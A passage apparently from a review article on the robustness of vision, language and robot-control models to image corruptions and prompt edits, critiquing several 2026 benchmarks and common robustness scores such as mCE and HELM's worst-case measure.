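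Some of the answers counted as errors on MMBench may be correct. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers after every edit and do not report checking whether they were still right. Inverting the colours means a red car is no longer red, and mirroring moves an object from the left to the right. The MMBench category with the largest average drop was image style, where converting a photograph to greyscale or adding heavy effects could easily change the answer. The losses from flips and colour changes are therefore upper limits on the models' errors until someone relabels the edited pictures.

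The 31-point loss from upsampling, in the top row, is also hard to interpret. Upsampling enlarges a picture, by a factor of six at the strongest setting, and enlarging alone need not remove any information. If the software did nothing else, nearly all of the loss would be excess loss, but if it also cropped the result back to the original size, most of the picture would be gone. Saxena and colleagues attribute the damage to interpolation, which fills in new pixels between the old ones, but they don't compare upsampling with a crop.

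Removing the pictures lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, which is direct evidence that MMMU-Pro scores depend less on the pictures. A small drop from corrupted images on MMMU-Pro can therefore be a large share of the benefit of having a picture. Strong zoom blur removed 78% of that benefit on MMMU-Pro, compared with 25% on MMBench.

The gap between benchmarks also depends on the measure. Averaged over the strongest corruptions, the models changed from right to wrong on 6.3% of MMBench questions and from wrong to right on 1.8%. On MMMU-Pro the figures were 4.5% and 2.8%. The accuracy drop is therefore almost three times as large on MMBench (4.5 points against 1.7), but the flip rates, which count changes in both directions, are close (8.1% and 7.3%). For the mildest corruptions, MMMU-Pro has the higher flip rate.

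Models that made better use of the pictures sometimes looked less robust. Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the pictures in MMMU-Pro, and on average it scored slightly higher when they were corrupted. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on clean questions when it answered directly, and the corruptions lowered its score by about half a point on average. The version that reasons before answering scored 50.0% and lost 3.8 points, a larger loss even as a share of the clean score. The mastery view predicts the opposite. The reasoning version's extra right answers probably came from questions that require the picture, although Saxena and colleagues don't report its score without pictures.

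Stronger settings did not always do more damage, so "mild" and "strong" are poor guides to how much a corruption will hurt a model. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points on MMBench under mild glass blur and 4.1 points under the strongest. Glass blur scrambles nearby pixels and then smooths the result. The listed settings vary only the smoothing, and extra smoothing may have hidden some of the scrambling.

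### Documents, charts and diagrams

Some questions about pictures require reading the text in them. Optical character recognition (OCR) is the automatic reading of text in images. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compares 482 questions on documents, receipts, handwriting, street signs and similar text with 330 questions on charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

A preliminary test of six models used 18 corruptions on 100 questions. The corruptions were matched in strength using a learned measure of how different two pictures look, which makes comparisons between blur and noise fairer than in most studies. The average relative drop was 45% for glass blur, 29% for motion blur and 27% for defocus blur, compared with 12% for Gaussian noise and 9% for shot noise, which imitates the graininess of dim light. It was 4% for fog and 2% for frost. Noise therefore hurt reading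 much less than blur did, whereas it hurt segmentation with an ordinary ResNet-50 more.

Pixelation did the most damage, 46%, but Cheng and colleagues left it out of the main test because it made the characters unrecognisable. Its damage was mostly ceiling loss. They chose glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, snow and "color shift", each at three strengths. Color shift moves the red, green and blue layers of the picture apart by a few pixels, like a misaligned print, without changing the palette.

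Across 18 systems, the worst of the 15 corruption settings lowered scores by an average of 17% from their clean level on text and documents, and by 32% on charts, tables and diagrams. Averaged over all 15 settings, the losses were about 6% and 9%. So charts, tables and diagrams were only slightly more fragile in general but far more fragile under particular corruptions, mainly color shift. The strongest color shift lowered several systems' scores on these images by over 40%.

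Sampling noise adds a little to the difference between the two sets, because the lowest of 15 scores tends to be lower in a smaller test, and leaked questions may add more. Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 the questions without the pictures and inspected the ones it got right. They suspect that about 10% of the first set and 5% of the second had leaked into the model's training data. A model that remembers an answer will give it however badly the picture is corrupted, so the extra leakage would make the first set look more robust.

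The results are mixed on whether models that do better on clean images also hold up better on corrupted ones. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the highest clean score on charts and diagrams, 78.2%, but kept only 62% of it in the worst setting. Gemini-3-Flash started at 71.5% and kept 86%. Testing the same model with and without a prompt to reason step by step gives a cleaner comparison. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the prompt raised clean accuracy by 25 points on text and documents and by 27 points on charts and diagrams. The share it kept in the worst setting rose from 77% to 87% on text and documents but fell from 63% to 59% on charts and diagrams. Two other models kept slightly more on both sets when prompted this way, so the fall isn't a general rule. But higher clean accuracy protected performance more reliably on documents than on charts.

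One system used a separate program to turn pictures into text, then gave the text to GPT-5.1. It scored 26.4% on charts and diagrams and kept 98% of that score on average when the pictures were corrupted. GPT-5.1 with direct access to the pictures scored 49.7% and kept 93%, so it was still about 20 points ahead on corrupted pictures. The text-based system probably looked more robust because plain text had already lost the lines and positions that corruption would have disturbed.

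### Chemistry and mathematics

Rehman and Shafique (2026) argue in *BRUCE*, on weak evidence, that questions about chemistry diagrams are more fragile than mathematical ones. They blurred, rotated and cropped the pictures, and lowered their contrast, in two chemistry tests and in MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning from pictures.

The seven models did very poorly on the harder chemistry test, which came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They scored between 0% and 21.7% on the clean pictures, and five of them scored higher on the corrupted ones. The clean scores are all multiples of 1/46, so the test probably had only 46 questions. Rehman and Shafique nevertheless count this test as the most sensitive, partly because corrupted scores stayed below 25%, although clean scores did too.

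They also rely on an index that combines lost accuracy with changes in the variety of the answers, in how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and in the kinds of error. A model can score as damaged on this index even when its accuracy has improved. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy rose from 13.0% to 17.8% on this test, but its index was 0.254, higher than its 0.108 on MathVista.

The easier chemistry test allows a better comparison. GPT-4.1 lost 4.9 points on it and 2.0 on MathVista, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 3.1 and 1.0. InternVL2.5-8B lost less on the chemistry test (1.1) than on MathVista (2.5). LLaVA-NeXT's average score did not change on either test, which suggests that it was hardly using the images. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that either subject is more fragile.

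Rehman and Shafique also cropped increasingly large parts of each picture from one side. They classified the resulting errors and report that failures of symbolic reasoning were the most common. But a model's written reasoning may not show why it failed, and they did not check the classification by restoring the missing information. About 3,400 errors involved the labels of the answer options, which were sometimes inside the picture. If the crop removed the options, the model could not have recovered them by reasoning.

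### Why blur, noise and distortion threaten different tasks

Noise changes individual pixels but leaves large shapes intact. A classifier can combine evidence from the whole picture, and random errors in different places partly cancel out. Segmentation needs a decision at each pixel, so errors in local texture can affect the output directly. This could explain why noise damaged segmentation so much with an ordinary ResNet-50. In a partial test of this explanation, Kamann and Rother removed a component that lets a network draw on a wider area around each pixel, retrained the network, and found it less robust to many corruptions. This result fits the explanation but doesn't show that segmentation needs the component more than classification does.

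What the network learned matters at least as much. The difference between the ordinary ResNet-50 and ANT is evidence for this, because they share an architecture and did the same task on the same noisy pictures.

Blur removes fine detail and softens edges. A large dog may remain easy to recognise, but its outline becomes harder to place, and a small dog in the background may vanish. Detection scoring magnifies such errors. It measures the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes (their shared area divided by their combined area) and averages the results over required overlaps from 50% to 95%. If blur shifts a box sideways by 4 pixels, the overlap for a square object 100 pixels wide is 96/104, or 92%, which meets all but the strictest requirements. For an object 20 pixels wide, it is 16/24, or 67%, which fails more than half of them. Segmentation scoring also uses overlap, but it has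 no minimum required overlap, and the same 4-pixel shift barely matters for a large region such as the sky. This may be why blur hurt detection more, but Yamada and Otani did not test it. One test would be to rescore the same boxes with only the 50% requirement.

Letters are especially vulnerable to blur because their strokes may be only a few pixels wide. Noise usually leaves a stroke visible among the specks, while blur can close the gap that separates a "c" from an "o". In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues used matched corruptions and got results consistent with this explanation, but they did not measure how many characters the models misread, so it remains untested.

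Geometric distortion moves objects without necessarily removing them, which changes the correct answer for some tasks but not others. A rotated cat is still a cat, but its bounding box moves. A tester who distorted the image but kept the old boxes would count correct detections as errors. Kamann and Rother therefore distorted the correct pixel labels together with the images, and their ResNet-50 system lost only 7 points. Yamada and Otani left geometric changes out of PRIME for the same reason.

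Vision-language models are scored on answers rather than bounding boxes, yet strong elastic distortion was among the most harmful corruptions in both benchmarks that Saxena and colleagues used. Most of these models divide a picture into small square patches and encode each one. Saxena and colleagues suggest that scrambling the contents of a patch may produce an encoding unlike any produced in training, whereas changes in brightness or compression preserve the arrangement within each patch. They report no experiment that varies the patches to test this hypothesis. Distortion can also destroy information, for example by making small text illegible, and the two causes are hard to separate without human scores on the same pictures.

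In reasoning tasks, small perception errors can compound. Suppose a question requires reading five values from a chart, and corruption lowers the chance of reading each one correctly from 95% to 90%. If the errors are independent, the chance of reading all five correctly falls from 77% to 59%. Cheng and colleagues propose that later reasoning amplifies reading errors in this way. One could test this by giving a model the corrupted image and a correct list of its values. If accuracy returned to normal, misreading would be the cause. Otherwise, the corruption would also be disrupting how the model combines the values.

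## Statistical studies: what predicts the damage

Experiments with one or two edits can show that a particular task depends on word order or on fine detail in a picture, but not how common such dependence is. Other researchers have looked for predictors of damage across many tasks or edits, such as the model's accuracy on the task or how easily the model can detect the edit.

### The case for mastery

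Ashury-Tahan and colleagues propose the simplest predictor, how well the model does the task. They reason that if a question is easy for a model, it will stay easy however it is presented. Models should then become robust on each task as they become good at it, and a model that is fragile on a hard task may be dependable on an easy one. They suggest that researchers could spend less effort on measuring robustness separately.

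The study tested nine models with publicly available weights on 100 items from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, which asks whether a film review is favourable, with an average accuracy of 97%. The hardest was GPQA, at 45%. Each item had 24 versions, which combined two prompt wordings, two numbers of worked examples (two or four), two temperatures and three noise settings. The noise settings were no noise, each space replaced with another character, such as a tab, and random strings added at the start and end.

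Across 54 pairs of average accuracy and output consistency, one for each model on each dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and gave the same answer to all 24 versions of 81% to 94% of the reviews. The team's random baseline, which assumes that a model's chance of success is the same on every item and independent across versions, gives a consistency of only 33% to 54% on IMDB.

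Their evidence that edits act as interchangeable noise comes from an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in a result each factor explains. About 70% of the tests showed no significant effect of wording, examples, noise or temperature, and no factor explained more than about 0.5% of the variation in whether answers were right.

They also reanalysed ToRR, a benchmark of ten datasets that require reasoning about tables. ToRR measures robustness as one minus the average gap between a model's best and worst scores on an item. Across its datasets, average performance and robustness had a correlation of 0.91. On WikiTableQuestions, most models scored 80% to 90% and had a robustness of about 0.75. On FinQA, a finance dataset, scores were typically around 40% and robustness about 0.5.

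### Weaknesses in the evidence

Accuracy and consistency partly measure the same thing, because both count the items that a model gets right every time. A model with nearly 100% accuracy must also be highly consistent. If its answers to the different versions of an item are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, so a model with an average accuracy of 99% over 24 versions can be inconsistent on at most 24 × 1% = 24% of items. At 97% accuracy, the limit is 72%, so accuracy alone doesn't guarantee the high consistency on IMDB.

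The random baseline is also easy to beat. A model that always gives the same wrong answers to the same 20% of items is perfectly consistent, yet the baseline for its 80% accuracy is close to zero. On IMDB, suppose a model always gets 90% of the reviews right and has a 60% chance of being right on each version of the other 10%. Its accuracy is 96%, which gives a baseline of 38%. Its consistency is 90%, which is within the observed range. Ordinary differences in difficulty between reviews could therefore explain the gap between consistency and the baseline. Running one version of each item 24 times would give a better baseline.

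At the other extreme, a model can be consistent because it nearly always fails. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4% on FinQA and had the highest robustness of the 14 models listed, 0.63. The correlation between score and robustness on FinQA is about −0.1 across all 14 models and about 0.6 without Llama 3.1 8B, so the mastery view fits reasonably well for models that can do at least some of the task.

Models with almost the same accuracy can also differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b was 78% consistent and gpt-oss-20b was 56% consistent, though their accuracy differed by one point. With 100 items, chance is unlikely to produce a gap of 22 points. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report this case and accept that models differ in robustness, but they consider such differences modest next to the overall trend.

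The tiny effect sizes in the analysis of variance don't rule out substantial harm. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%, and half of the answers come from edited prompts. The edit explains only about 1% of the variance in right and wrong answers, because most of the variance is within the edited group and within the unedited group. The largest effect, 0.5% on RewardBench (a test of judging chatbot answers), could therefore reflect a loss of about six points. This factor, which the researchers call prompt variation, had a significant effect on four of the datasets but not on IMDB or GPQA. The researchers analysed each dataset separately, so they did not test whether the effect really differed between datasets.

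The main result can't show whether perturbation and task interact either. It uses one consistency score per model and task, computed over all 24 versions, which measures how fragile a task is in general. Even a perfect correlation between that score and accuracy wouldn't show whether typos hurt one task and shuffling hurts another. For example, the score couldn't show that typos hurt GPT-5.2 far more on IFEval than on MMLU.

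Finally, the edits were mild. Most changed the format or the settings and left the question's words intact, so the study can't show that misspelling or shuffling those words would act as the same kind of noise. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say their conclusions may not extend to adversarial attacks, edits that change the meaning, or agents that use tools. They also warn that they tested no closed models and that the relationship may be weaker on other kinds of task.

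### Edits that a model can easily detect

An older line of work looks for the predictor in the edit. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, proposed that an edit does more harm to a model that can easily learn to recognise it. They call this property learnability and measure it in three steps:

1. Give every text a random label, 0 or 1, unrelated to its content.
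2. Apply the edit to some of the training texts labelled 1, choosing each with probability p.
3. Train the model to predict the labels, then compare its accuracy on test texts labelled 1 with and without the edit.

Learnability is the difference between the two accuracies. It is 1 for a model that recognises the edit perfectly and predicts label 1 only when the edit is present, because that model scores 100% on the edited texts and 0% on the unedited ones. A model that has learned nothing about the edit scores the same on both, so its learnability is 0. The team repeated this for values of p from 0.001 to 1 and took an average weighted toward the low values. When p was 1, every model learned to spot every edit, so the differences were in how few examples a model needed.

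The causal argument depends on the random labels, which break the link between a review's label and its words, as randomisation in a medical trial breaks the link between a treatment and the patients' prior health. If the team had added typos only to favourable reviews, a model could have predicted the label from either the typos or the favourable words. With random labels, the difference in accuracy is the effect of the edit on the trained model's predictions.

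The researchers tested four models, including BERT and RoBERTa, with eight edits on film reviews, business reviews and pairs of possibly duplicate questions. On film reviews, replacing letters with digits ("str4nge") was the easiest edit to learn on average, and adding or removing spaces was the hardest. They then trained the models normally and measured the accuracy lost to each edit. Edits that were easier to learn tended to do more damage. The rank correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64 on film reviews, −0.82 on business reviews and −0.70 on question pairs, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

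A plausible explanation is that a conspicuous edit greatly changes how the model represents the text, which makes the edit both easy to recognise and disruptive. The causal argument doesn't establish this, because it concerns only the effect of an edit within the learnability test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that learnability causes fragility. Each correlation also comes from at most 32 combinations of the same four models and eight edits, so the data points aren't independent.

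These results are evidence that edits are not all interchangeable, at least for those models. But learnability could at best predict how harmful an edit is in general. It can't explain why the same edit hurts some tasks more than others, because the labels are random and an edit's learnability is therefore the same whatever the task. Shuffling, for example, is equally easy to spot whether the task is to judge a text's grammar or its opinion.

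### Splitting the variance by item and by prompt

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of edits. It applied 15 prompt edits to six multiple-choice tests and measured how much of the variation in a model's correctness came from the questions and how much from the edits.

Let qᵢ be the share of versions of item i that the model answers correctly. The variance in right and wrong answers then splits exactly into two parts:

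total variance = variance of qᵢ between items + average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

The first part is large when some items are reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard. The second is large when the model gets the same item right in some versions and wrong in others. The second part's share of the total is the brittleness score. These three invented models all have an accuracy of 80% and therefore a total variance of 0.16:

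| Model's results on 100 items | Variance between items | Variance within items | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 always right, 20 always wrong | 0.16 | 0 | 0% |
| 60 always right, 40 right half the time | 0.06 | 0.10 | 62.5% |
| All right in 80% of versions | 0 | 0.16 | 100% |

The brittleness score was roughly half for most of the models with public weights and more than about a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It was over half on MMLU and GPQA and lower on the other four tests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have become similarly competent on MMLU and GPQA and now differ mainly in robustness. This is hard to believe for GPQA, where the nine models in the mastery study averaged only 45%. A model that makes a new random guess among four options each time has a qᵢ of about 25% on every item and a brittleness score close to 100%. Poor mastery could therefore explain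 the high brittleness score on GPQA.

We also can't tell from a high brittleness score whether edits are interchangeable. The variance within items could come from one edit that hurts nearly every item, from different edits that hurt different items, or from chance differences between runs. The team ran each version once, so they treat their estimate as an upper limit on the effect of the edits. They note that a harsher set of edits would raise every model's score.

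The results for each group of edits are more informative. The next table gives the average loss in points across the six tests from the most harmful edit in each group. Word changes include typos, deleted minor words and misplaced spaces. Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

| Model | Clean score | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
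|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

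Changing the words of the question did the most consistent damage, lowering every model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Padding ranged from nearly harmless to the most damaging edit, depending on the model. The comparison makes word changes look slightly more damaging than they are relative to the other groups, because their worst result is picked from six edits and each other group's from three. The default typo setting is also severe, since it gives each word a 50% chance of being altered.

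This table gives the mastery view limited support. Across the eight models, the correlation between the clean score and the average of the four losses is −0.85, but it weakens to about −0.3 without Llama-3.1-8B. A separate test avoided comparing different models by using only Claude Opus 4.5. Asking it to reason step by step raised its clean accuracy from 92.0% to 93.0% and reduced its average loss under three word-level edits from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Both changes are consistent with the mastery view, but they are small.

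The differences are much larger on two tests where models write out an answer, HumanEval (short programs) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). The last three columns show points lost, so a negative number is a gain.

| Model and task | Clean score | Word changes | Padding | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, programming | 37.2 | 36.3 | 6.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, arithmetic | 65.1 | 14.9 | 44.6 | 11.3 |
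| Llama-3.3-70B, programming | 47.6 | 45.7 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 53.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | −11.8 |

Llama's clean scores on programming and arithmetic were only six points apart, yet word changes eliminated nearly all of its programming score and hardly affected its arithmetic score. Word changes hurt Qwen far more than padding did in programming, but padding hurt it far more in arithmetic, a reversal that mastery of the tasks can't explain.

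Scoring probably accounts for much of it. Romanou and colleagues found that models copied the damage into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", and a program with a stray space in a name won't run. HumanEval also gives the model the opening lines of a program to complete. If the tests ran those damaged lines with the model's continuation, even a perfect continuation would fail. In arithmetic, both clean scores are surprisingly low for these models, and Llama gained 12 points from irrelevant additions to the prompt, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong because of their format.

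### A two-way table for GPT-5

These studies don't estimate the interaction term g directly. To do that, we need the results of the same edits on several tasks, which Otmakhova and colleagues provide. Here are GPT-5's flip rates, in percent, for 13 edits on four of their tasks:

| Edit | Name-finding | Pronoun resolution | Arithmetic | Instruction-following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-fashioned words | 7.7 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
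| Names and objects from other regions | 22.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Shorter or longer text | 9.7 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Spelling | 7.3 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Capitals | 9.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| Punctuation | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Replaced words | 8.5 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Negation | 10.5 | 22.4 | 7.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| Added opinion words | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
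| Casual style | 7.4 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Singapore English | 7.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Extra words after "and" or "or" | 11.7 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Passive voice | 8.3 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Average | 9.5 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 6.9 |

If the effects of task and edit were additive, each cell would equal the task's average plus the edit's average minus the overall average. For negation in name-finding, that gives 9.5 + 15.7 − 6.9 = 18.3. The actual figure is 10.5, so the remainder is −7.8. The sum of the squared remainders over all cells measures the variation that the task and edit averages don't explain.

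Some of this remainder is sampling error, because each cell comes from about 100 items. With 100 items, a true flip rate of 8% has a standard error of 2.7 points. The last column below estimates how much of the remainder sampling error would produce on average if there were no interaction. The estimate uses the published confidence intervals for name-finding and the usual standard-error formula for proportions elsewhere.

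| Edits included | Task | Edit | Remainder | Part of the remainder expected from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all 13 | 37% | 33% | 31% | 43% |
| GPT-5, without negation | 54% | 13% | 32% | 55% |
| GPT-5, ten label-preserving edits | 60% | 12% | 28% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, the same ten | 32% | 18% | 50% | 27% |

With all 13 edits, the remainder is more than twice what sampling error would produce. Almost two-thirds of it comes from two edits that can change the right answer, negation and the use of names and objects from other regions. The people who relabelled the edited items found that the regional edit changed the right answer in every name-finding item, as did adding words after "and" or "or". These results show that the harm depends on the combination of task and edit, but they don't contradict Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, whose claim covers only edits that preserve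 the meaning.

The third row therefore leaves out negation, the regional edit and the added words. Sampling error could explain most of the remaining interaction and much of the difference between edits. For GPT-5, these data are fairly consistent with the idea that label-preserving edits act as interchangeable noise.

For Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, which change does more damage depends on the task. In name-finding, changing capitals flipped 15.3% of its results and switching to the passive voice flipped 4.5%. In pronoun resolution, capitals flipped 5.1% and the passive 30.5%. The passive therefore flipped 10.8 percentage points less than capitals in name-finding and 25.4 points more in pronoun resolution, a swing of 36 points with a standard error of about 6. All five large language models in the study show this reversal, but its size varies. GPT-5's swing is 8 points, with a standard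 error of about 4.

Not all of GPT-5's large task share is evidence for mastery either, because some of it reflects differences in the tasks' noise floors. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at temperature 1, and their flip rates in name-finding never fell below 6.3% and 8.2%, respectively, under any edit. The other three large models ran at temperature 0, and their lowest rates were between 1.0% and 2.2%. This suggests that several percentage points of GPT-5's apparent fragility in name-finding are run-to-run noise.

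The contrast between Llama and GPT-5 suggests that the two views can be reconciled if the interaction between task and edit shrinks as models improve. Llama probably relied on word order to resolve pronouns, so the passive voice disrupted its answers. GPT-5 had fewer flips on pronouns overall, and the passive affected it much less. Its greater mastery may have removed the excess loss specific to that combination of task and edit. Two models are too few to establish this, and with 100 items per cell, the analysis could miss interactions of several points in GPT-5.

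## What a single robustness number hides

The table of GPT-5's flip rates has 52 results for one model on four tasks. Someone choosing between ten models wants something shorter, so benchmark designers usually combine such results into one score. Any way of combining them involves assumptions about which failures matter.

### How the common scores work

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, proposed a widely used score for images, the mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C. For each of the 15 corruptions, they add up a network's error rates at five strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

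CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The mCE is the average of the 15 CE values, multiplied by 100. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

Dividing a network's error rate on each corruption by AlexNet's stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, but the choice can change which network wins. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 90% of noisy pictures and 50% of brightened ones. Network X misclassifies 60% and 30%, and network Y 70% and 22%. X has the lower average error (45% against 46%), so it wins if the baseline is always wrong. If the baseline is AlexNet, Y wins because it has the lower score (61 against 63).

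The mCE also gives every corruption equal weight. ImageNet-C has four kinds of blur and three kinds of noise, so blur counts for more than noise whatever camera the buyer uses. One bad score can also heavily affect the average. SqueezeNet, a small network, had an mCE of 104.4, slightly worse than AlexNet's. It was better than AlexNet in fog, brightness and contrast, but scored 134 under JPEG compression.

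Even mCE scores from different papers may not be comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so it specifies whose AlexNet figures it used and also reports the plain average error.

A network can have a low mCE because its clean accuracy is high, even if corruption still does a lot of harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative mCE, which subtracts clean error from both the network's corrupted error and AlexNet's before dividing. ResNet-50's mCE was 76.7, a large improvement on AlexNet, but it was no better than AlexNet by the relative measure. For example, suppose a new network cuts the clean error from 44% to 24% and the corrupted error from 80% to 61%. It makes fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures, but corruption now adds 37 points of error instead of 36.

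For text, testers often average the change in score over all the edits. Gains then cancel losses, as they do in the accuracy drop.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark known as HELM, uses the worst case instead. It takes a model's lowest score on any version of an item and averages these minimums:

robustness = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ m(i, j)

where m(i, j) is the score on version j of item i, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The unedited item is always one of the versions, so robustness can't exceed clean accuracy. HELM leaves out tasks such as summarisation, where it is hard to specify how an edit should change the right answer.

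Like output consistency, a worst-case score falls as the tester adds versions of each input. Run-to-run noise also lowers it, and an edit that corrects a wrong answer doesn't change it.

A model's average and worst-case scores can differ widely. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 items right, and each of five edits breaks 10 of those 90. In one model the edits all break the same 10 items, and in the other each edit breaks a different 10. Both models average 80% on edited items, but their HELM scores, which use the worst case for each item, are 80% and 40%. The average is more useful to someone who cares about the total number of errors, and the worst case to someone who needs a request to work however a user types it.

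### Two opposite profiles with the same average

The results of Otmakhova and colleagues include a near-tie between two very different models. These are average flip rates over all 17 edits that they applied to name-finding and pronoun resolution:

| Model | Name-finding | Pronoun resolution | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.3% | 7.7% | 8.50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.4% | 10.7% | 8.55% |

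If name-finding has weight w and pronoun resolution has weight 1 − w, GPT-5 averages 7.7 + 1.6w and Llama averages 10.7 − 4.3w. The averages are equal when w is 3.0/5.9, or about 0.51. GPT-5 looks more robust below that weight, and Llama looks more robust above it. A company that mostly needs to find names in documents might set w at 0.7, which gives 8.8% for GPT-5 and 7.7% for Llama.

The choice of edits matters as much as the choice of weights. The next table, calculated from the published results, shows the effect of leaving out one edit. "Derived words" is the edit that replaces a plain word with one built from a prefix or suffix, such as "killed" with "assassinated".

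| Edits included | GPT-5, average | Llama, average | Value of w at which the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 0.51 |
| Without the passive voice | 8.5% | 8.0% | 0.39 |
| Without derived words | 8.6% | 9.0% | 0.57 |

Adding the passive voice to the other 16 edits would erase Llama's half-point lead. Neither list of edits is obviously the right one.

The comparison also overstates GPT-5's flip rates, because its higher temperature setting added run-to-run noise. If that noise accounted for 3 of its 9.3 points in name-finding, which is a guess but a plausible one, the edits would account for only 6.3. GPT-5 would then be slightly ahead of Llama in name-finding as well as in pronoun resolution, and no choice of w would put Llama first.

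### What a success rate leaves out

Most scores record only whether the model succeeded. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) examines how models succeeded when they controlled a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The team tested tasks such as moving a bowl onto a plate under seven kinds of perturbation, including a new camera angle, different lighting and sensor noise.

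Each successful run was measured for its duration, the total opening and closing of the gripper, and the jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. The table shows results for two models on tasks about where objects are, under a new camera angle. The last three rows compare successful runs under the new angle with successful runs under the original conditions.

| Measure | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
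|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

The two models look equally robust by success rate, but π0.5 became much slower and jerkier, which matters to anyone who has to maintain the arm or work beside it. In one run that counted as a success, the arm dropped the bowl and picked it up again.

Behaviour can also change even when the success rate barely does. On the same tasks, a new background lowered π0.5's success rate only from 98.8% to 97.1%, but increased gripper movement by 26.4%. Across 63 combinations of model, perturbation and group of tasks, larger drops in success rate tended to accompany larger changes in duration, jerk and gripper movement, though the correlations were only moderate (0.40 to 0.56).

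VLANeXt is not steadier in every respect. On another group of tasks, which involve varied objects, the new camera angle increased VLANeXt's gripper movement by 43.0% but reduced π0.5's by 1.6%. A single smoothness score would therefore have the same problem as a single success score.

Looking only at successful runs can make a perturbation seem milder than it is. If an arm can recover from a bad grasp without the perturbation but fails with it, those clumsy runs no longer count among the successes being compared. Higham and colleagues suggest this as one reason movement became less variable under some perturbations. They tested only simulated robots, so the size of these effects on real arms is unknown.

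### Failures that need two faults at once

Testers usually apply one perturbation at a time, but a user may send a blurred photograph with a mistyped question. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four small vision-language models on 1,500 questions about pictures, using five kinds of image corruption and five kinds of text edit, each at four strengths. That makes 40 single perturbations and 400 combinations of one image corruption with one text edit.

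Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 of the questions correctly both in their clean form and under each of the 40 perturbations applied alone, but it failed 28.7% of these under at least one combination of perturbations. Qwen3-VL failed 25.8% of the 658 questions that met the same condition. Yet across all the tests that paired one of these questions with one combination, the two models failed only 0.5% and 0.4%, respectively.

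The percentages are large partly because the test tries 400 combinations per question. If each combination had failed independently at Qwen2.5-VL's overall rate of 0.5%, about 87% of its questions would have failed at least once. Only 29% did, so the failures cluster on certain questions, with an average of about seven failing combinations per affected question. A user who sends one blurred picture with one mistyped question faces a risk near 0.5%, if the question passed the single tests. The 29% figure matters more to a developer who wants to guarantee that a particular question always works.

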